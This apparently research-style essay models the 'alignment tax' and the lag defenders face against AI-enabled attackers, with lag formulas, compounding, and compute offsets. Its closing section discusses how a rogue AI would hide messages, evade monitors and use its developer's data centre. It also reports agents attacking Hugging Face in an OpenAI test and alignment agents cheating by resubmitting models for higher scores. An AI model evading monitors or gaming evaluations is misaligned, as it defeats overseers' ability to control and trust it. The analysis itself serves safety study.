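People outside the programmes do benefit from fixes in software they share with the partners. A bank in Kenya that runs Firefox got Mozilla's 271 fixes without using Mythos Preview. But publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. Epoch AI found in October that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks from Firefox fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker with a weaker model can therefore exploit flaws that a stronger one found, as long as people are slow to update.

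The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes Papadatos, a critic of open-weight models, who points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. An early fix by a vetted firm can temporarily increase the danger for a slow organisation outside the restricted-access programmes, because more people learn about the existing flaw.

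### The lag for three defenders

With these values, the formula gives a rough lag for three kinds of defender. All numbers in the table are estimates in months, and a negative lag means the defender is ahead.

| Defender | Wait (D) | Capability lost (G/g) | Attacker's distance (H) | Lag (L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted firm, attacker has an open-weight model | 0 to 1 | 0 | 4 to 7 | −7 to −3 |
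| Firm using public models, attacker has an open-weight model | 0 to 2 | 0 | 4 to 7 | −7 to −2 |
| Firm using public models, attacker runs the frontier model itself | 0 to 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 2 |

The figure for the vetted firm's wait is a guess at how long approval and setup take, and the wait could be close to zero for a firm already in a programme. The range for the public wait comes from two cases. GPT-6 Astra went from selected organisations to paying users within days, while about two months passed between Mythos Preview and Fable 5, the first public model of that class. OpenAI's customers waited 0.6 to 1.5 months after GPT-6.1 was cancelled, which is within that range.

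The capability lost is set to zero because the estimates of H compare finished models, so a closed model's score already reflects anything it lost in safety training. Subtracting that loss would count it twice. The assumption is weaker in the last row, because the attacker there may have a version that never went through safety training, which would lengthen the firm's lag by an amount that nobody has published.

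If refusals force the firm using public models to fall back on an open-weight model, it loses its lead over an attacker with the same model, and its lag is about zero plus the time it takes to set the model up. Against an attacker who runs the frontier model, its lag becomes 4 to 7 months. A vetted firm's model refuses less, so its lag in the same situation would be about 0 to 1 month.

Even a vetted firm can be further behind if the attacker is an unreleased model, like the OpenAI prototype in the Hugging Face attack. No defender outside OpenAI could have had an equally capable model, however long they waited.

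## Whether the lag compounds and whether resources can offset it

The three defenders' lags apply to a single moment. If the alignment tax were a one-off delay, a careful developer would stay the same number of months behind in later years. But safety work might also slow every later step, and the careful developer would then fall a little further behind each month.

Suppose a reckless developer's models improve by g points a month and a careful developer's by (1 − t)g, where t is the share of growth that the careful developer gives up. If they start level, then after T months the careful developer has made as much progress as its rival made in (1 − t)T months. It trails by

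lag = T − (1 − t)T = t × T

At t = 10%, the lag is 1.2 months after a year and 2.4 months after two. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, which is close to recent estimates, then after a year the reckless developer's model can handle tasks 2^(1.2/4) ≈ 1.23 times as long.

| Months elapsed | Lag at t = 10% | Rival's tasks are longer by a factor of | Lag at t = 25% | Rival's tasks are longer by a factor of |
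|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.2 months | 1.23 | 3 months | 1.68 |
| 24 | 2.4 months | 1.52 | 6 months | 2.83 |
| 36 | 3.6 months | 1.87 | 9 months | 4.76 |

A defender whose supplier starts three months ahead of such a rival would lose that lead after 30 months at t = 10% and after 12 months at t = 25%.

This lag grows only against a rival that makes its own progress. A criminal who jailbreaks each of the careful developer's new models is slowed down too, so the gap between the criminal and the hospital doesn't grow. Developers of open-weight models are a mixed case. They train their own models and would continue if the leading companies slowed down, but they also use methods those companies publish.

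Nobody has measured t. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 lasted 25 days in total, about 7% of a year. If OpenAI paused for that long every year and lost all progress on those days, the pauses alone would make t about 7%. If it never pauses again, they caused a single delay of less than a month.

### Why a constant handicap might stop growing

A developer that permanently puts 10% less effort into capability research doesn't necessarily grow 10% more slowly forever. The reason comes from the economics of research, which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply to AI. (The lead author is Tom Cunningham of METR, not the Cunningham who studied Anthropic's filters.)

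The analysis starts from a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones, in which new ideas may get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Studies of other industries suggest that ideas do get harder to find, in which case steady progress takes ever more research effort. In the long run, the pace of progress depends on how fast that effort grows, while the amount of effort at any moment affects only how far along the developer is. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research inputs at leading AI developers, mainly staff and computing for experiments, roughly triple each year.

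Suppose a careful developer always has 10% less research effort than a reckless one because it spends the difference on safety. Effort that triples in a year takes about 1.15 months to grow by the missing amount, so the careful developer follows the same path as its rival that much later. The lag grows for a while after the cut begins and then settles at about 1.15 months, instead of growing by 1.2 months every year. Cunningham and colleagues don't discuss the alignment tax, but this follows from their model.

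The lag would keep growing if falling behind also slowed the growth of the careful developer's resources. More capable AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this is already happening inside AI companies. If customers leave a careful developer because its model is slower or refuses too much, its computing budget grows more slowly than its rival's, and t × T then describes the lag better. The lag would also keep growing if each new generation of models needed a larger share of the budget for safety than the last.

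### When AI does the research

A stronger reason to expect the lag to compound is that AI now helps build its successors. Better AI finds better algorithms, which improve the next AI, so a developer with slightly worse models also has slightly worse AI researchers.

Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would become a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress speeds up even if people stop adding staff and chips. Three quantities decide it:

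1. How much algorithmic efficiency a developer gains from more research effort. They estimate that 1% more effort eventually brings about 1% more efficiency, where efficiency is the inverse of the computing needed to reach a given capability.
2. How much capability it gains from more efficiency. Here the estimate is that 1% more efficiency adds about 0.065 points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index.
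3. How much research effort it gains from one more point of capability. There is almost no direct evidence on this.

Based on the efficiency estimates, 15% more research effort adds roughly one point of capability. The loop therefore sustains itself if each new point raises research effort by at least 15%.

The best available guess is about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when nobody had clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that a later Claude model made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and faster engineers don't speed up research by the same factor, because experiments also need chips.

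A loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still widen a gap. If the alignment tax costs a careful developer one point, its research effort falls by about 9%, which eventually costs it another 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.59 points. Losing those costs a further 0.35, and so on, until the total comes to

1/(1 − 0.59) ≈ 2.4 points

If the true productivity gain was twofold, the total would be only about 1.4 points. At 15% per point, the total has no limit, and a small initial difference keeps growing. This calculation assumes that the tax reduces the AI's research ability as much as its score. That may be too pessimistic, because a developer can use a version without the public safeguards for its own research, though it would still have to monitor that version.

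The threshold is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but they also cite an estimate of a tenfold gain when every stage of training is counted. If that estimate is right and research inputs grew no faster than they assume, the threshold falls to about 7%, and 9% would be enough. But research inputs may be growing faster, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues also think the 9% has been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

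An acceleration could stop if researchers run out of chips for experiments, useful data or people with good judgement about what to try. AI might also improve only the parts of training that are easy to improve, and those gains could run out. For example, software that already runs at half its maximum efficiency can get only twice as fast. A lag could therefore widen quickly during a burst of progress and then level off.

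An acceleration might also be limited to work that a computer can easily check, such as software and mathematics. Much of hacking seems to be this kind of work, because an attacker's AI can tell whether it has broken in. If so, defenders could face rapidly accelerating cyberattacks before medicine changes much.

The most direct evidence so far comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5.5, published in September. It reports that internal measures don't show that AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. Anthropic also judges the model to be far from replacing its researchers and engineers. METR tested the model over ten working days to help assess whether it would dramatically speed up Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. Anthropic describes METR's findings as consistent with its own. METR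 calls its evaluation preliminary, and Anthropic had the chance to edit the summary.

A doubling is also a high bar. Suppose AI makes a reckless developer 1.5 times as fast, while a careful one that reviews its agents' work becomes only 1.3 times as fast. Neither has doubled its pace, but the careful developer has given up 1 − 1.3/1.5 ≈ 13% of the speed it could have had.

### A tax that rises and falls

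The safety effort a developer needs will probably change as its models improve. In *Safety tax functions*, Cotton-Barratt measures both safety and capability by the resources they take, such as money or researcher-months. A 10% tax means spending $10 on safety for every $100 on capability, so safety takes about 9% of the total budget. At a 100% tax, safety takes half the budget, and if progress is proportional to spending, capability growth halves too.

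When the tax changes over time, the lag is the sum of each month's loss, so a short, severe peak can cause a smaller lag than a mild tax that lasts for years. A developer that gives up half of its growth for three months falls 1.5 months behind, while one that gives up 10% for two years falls 2.4 months behind.

Cotton-Barratt guesses that how hard it would be for everyone to agree to do the safety work depends most on how high the tax peaks, then on how suddenly the peak arrives, how long it lasts and where the tax finally settles. He thinks developers would have a relatively easy time if safety never took more than 0.1% of what they spend on capability, but would need very serious coordination if it took 1,000 times as much as capability. A rival also gains most by skipping safety work during a high peak, even a short one.

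He expects a peak because a weak technology needs little safety work, and a mature one needs no more research into how to make it safe. In between, developers have to pay for unfinished safety research. If capability arrives in large jumps, almost all additional work might have to go into safety for a while after each jump. OpenAI's autumn pause in training looks a little like this.

Cotton-Barratt thinks the tax for AI probably peaks when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent, or somewhat beyond human ability. If he is right, measurements on today's models are of little use for estimating that peak. The required effort also depends on how much risk people accept. Cotton-Barratt draws a separate curve for each level of risk, and the curves lie far apart when nobody knows how hard the safety problem is, as may be the case with AI.

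### Cheaper alignment research

AI that speeds up capability research may also speed up safety research, which would lower the tax. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this at Anthropic on ten known problems, including deception, flattery and vulnerability to jailbreaks.

For each problem, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and used it to train a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result on several safety tests, and the agents shared their scores and tried again. The program rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's performance in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

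The leading method for every problem also improved the model on a safety test the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers chose for further testing kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. Their ideas covered seven of the problems, and the agents found something better on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison gave the agents an advantage, because the people couldn't test and improve their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

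An agent still costs far less per hour than a researcher, at about $4 to run compared with $150 in pay. Five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight-hour day, but the $960 excludes the chips for training and the other models that planned and checked the work.

An experiment on a much stronger model is more relevant to the lag. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. After about 60 hours, its best attempt scored 65% on a simulated audit of the ten problems. The released model, which received all of that training, scored 72%. Sonnet 5 used about 2,400 training examples, while published training recipes for open-weight models use hundreds of thousands or more.

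This suggests that the time-to-deployment tax could fall from months to days for problems that developers already know how to measure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only three kinds of general ability. The methods may have damaged others, such as the coding skills that a hospital's security team relies on. They also didn't check whether the gains survive heavy training on other tasks. They report that about 2.4% of the agents' attempts involved cheating, mostly by resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance.

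They also worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each test was short. Some failures might appear only after an AI has worked on its own for days, so testing each fix would also take days. Feedback on capability research is easier to get. If AI speeds up capability research threefold and safety research only twofold, each new generation of models needs a larger share of the developer's effort to stay safe, and t rises.

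*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, raises a more serious problem. Much alignment research is hard to supervise and has no clear test of success. AI systems doing this research could make systematic mistakes that neither people nor other AI systems notice, even if none of them intends sabotage. The developer would then have a low alignment tax on paper, but would be selling customers a system it wrongly believed was aligned.

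### How much extra computing can make up for

Defenders with a worse system can still win if they have enough of it. A simple condition for holding off an attacker is

R^b × (1 − t) > k

R is how many times more computing the defenders have than the attacker. The exponent b describes how well extra computing turns into performance. If b is 1, ten times the computing gives ten times the performance, and if b is 0.5, it gives about 3.2 times. In this formula, t is the share of performance lost to trustworthiness, not the share of growth. The attacker's advantage is k, so k = 2 means that defenders need twice the attacker's performance to hold off an attack. Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption roughly corresponds to k = 1.

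The largest tax that defenders can bear is 1 − k/R^b. With R = 10, b = 0.5 and k = 2, that is 1 − 2/3.16 ≈ 37%. The answer changes a lot with the other numbers, even if the defenders keep their tenfold advantage:

| Returns to computing (b) | Maximum tax if k = 1 | If k = 2 | If k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 50% | None | None |
| 0.5 | 68% | 37% | 5% |
| 0.7 | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 90% | 80% | 70% |

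"None" means that the defenders lose even with no alignment tax at all.

A growing lag eventually reaches the 37% limit, beyond which defenders need more than ten times the attacker's computing power. If performance is proportional to the length of task a model can do, a developer that gives up 10% of its growth reaches that limit after about 26 months.

An alignment tax that uses up computing does less harm than one that lowers performance by the same percentage. OpenAI's monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors, so a fixed computing budget supports only 83% as much work. In the example, this lowers R from 10 to 8.3 and performance by 9%. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* presents an economic model of a similar choice, in which competing developers divide their spending between safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster, and performance, which determines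 how well they compete.

None of the four numbers is known, and b may be the hardest to estimate. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that ten times as much training computing adds about 15 points on Epoch AI's index, nearly the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. This doesn't show that b is high, because an index point isn't a unit of defence. The same data would also give a different b on another scale, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge for their own estimate. The condition works only if b, t and k all refer to the same thing, such as the number of serious flaws that a team finds and fixes in a week.

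They also estimate how far running more copies of a model can replace running a better one. One index point is worth roughly 16% to 35% more computing, so ten times as many copies would make up for a gap of about 8 to 15 points. Epoch AI put open-weight models about 8 points behind in May, so a hospital with enough money could, in principle, make up for a weaker model by running it more. But the estimate combines two studies that used different tasks and generations of models, and it assumes that many copies can share the work. Copies might split up a search through a million lines of code, but they would help less with a single flaw that the weaker model can't understand.

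R depends on which defender we mean. Legitimate users of AI together surely have far more computing power than criminals, but a small hospital may have less than the gang attacking it. An attacker can also concentrate on one target, while defenders have to spread their computing power across every target. Shared software is an exception, because one fix can protect every user.

k varies with the type of attack, and could be below 1 where defenders can examine their own systems before anyone attacks. Biology is probably much worse, if Barten and Martin's rating is right. The tax itself is uncertain too, because most measurements come from small models or crude training, and few of them cover defensive tasks.

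### Costs that only a rogue system bears

An AI that acts against its operators has no alignment tax, but it faces constraints that a defender such as a hospital doesn't. It has to pay for or break into the computers it runs on, and move when someone notices. It has to hide its messages and limit its activity to avoid detection. It also can't openly hire staff, sign a contract for chips or ask the police for help.

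Hiding and moving leave the rogue system only a share u of its computing for its real goal, which raises the defenders' advantage from R to R/u. If they take half of its computing, an advantage of 10 becomes 20, and the tax that defenders can bear in the earlier example rises from 37% to about 55%.

The rogue's growth would probably suffer more. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and that experiments took nearly all the rest. A rogue that wanted to keep improving would need enough stolen or rented chips for both. It would also benefit less from new ideas, because algorithms have improved faster for large training runs (about 2.5 times a year) than for small ones (about 1.5 times).

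If the rogue can't improve itself, compounding favors the defenders. Suppose it escapes with a model three months ahead of theirs, and their supplier progresses at 90% of the normal rate. The defenders catch up in about 3.3 months (3/0.9). The danger is greatest during those months, when the rogue is ahead and may do irreversible damage.

These burdens are much lighter for a rogue that stays inside its developer's data centre. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of OpenAI's own test, so they didn't need to find a computer of their own. A rogue there would also benefit from the developer's research, and might influence how the company trains the next model. Its main burden is doing the work that people assign to it while hiding its other activity from their monitors. People can switch it off once they catch it, so it depends almost entirely on secrecy.

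A reckless company or a hostile state has none of these expenses. It can buy chips openly, hire researchers and run large experiments, so it is the rival most likely to gain from an alignment tax that slows growth.

Nobody knows the value of u, and it surely varies with how well people are watching. Developers could estimate it for a rogue AI inside their own systems. Researchers already test monitoring by having a model play a misaligned AI. They could give that model a hidden task as well as its assigned work, then compare how much of the hidden task it finishes with and without a monitor.
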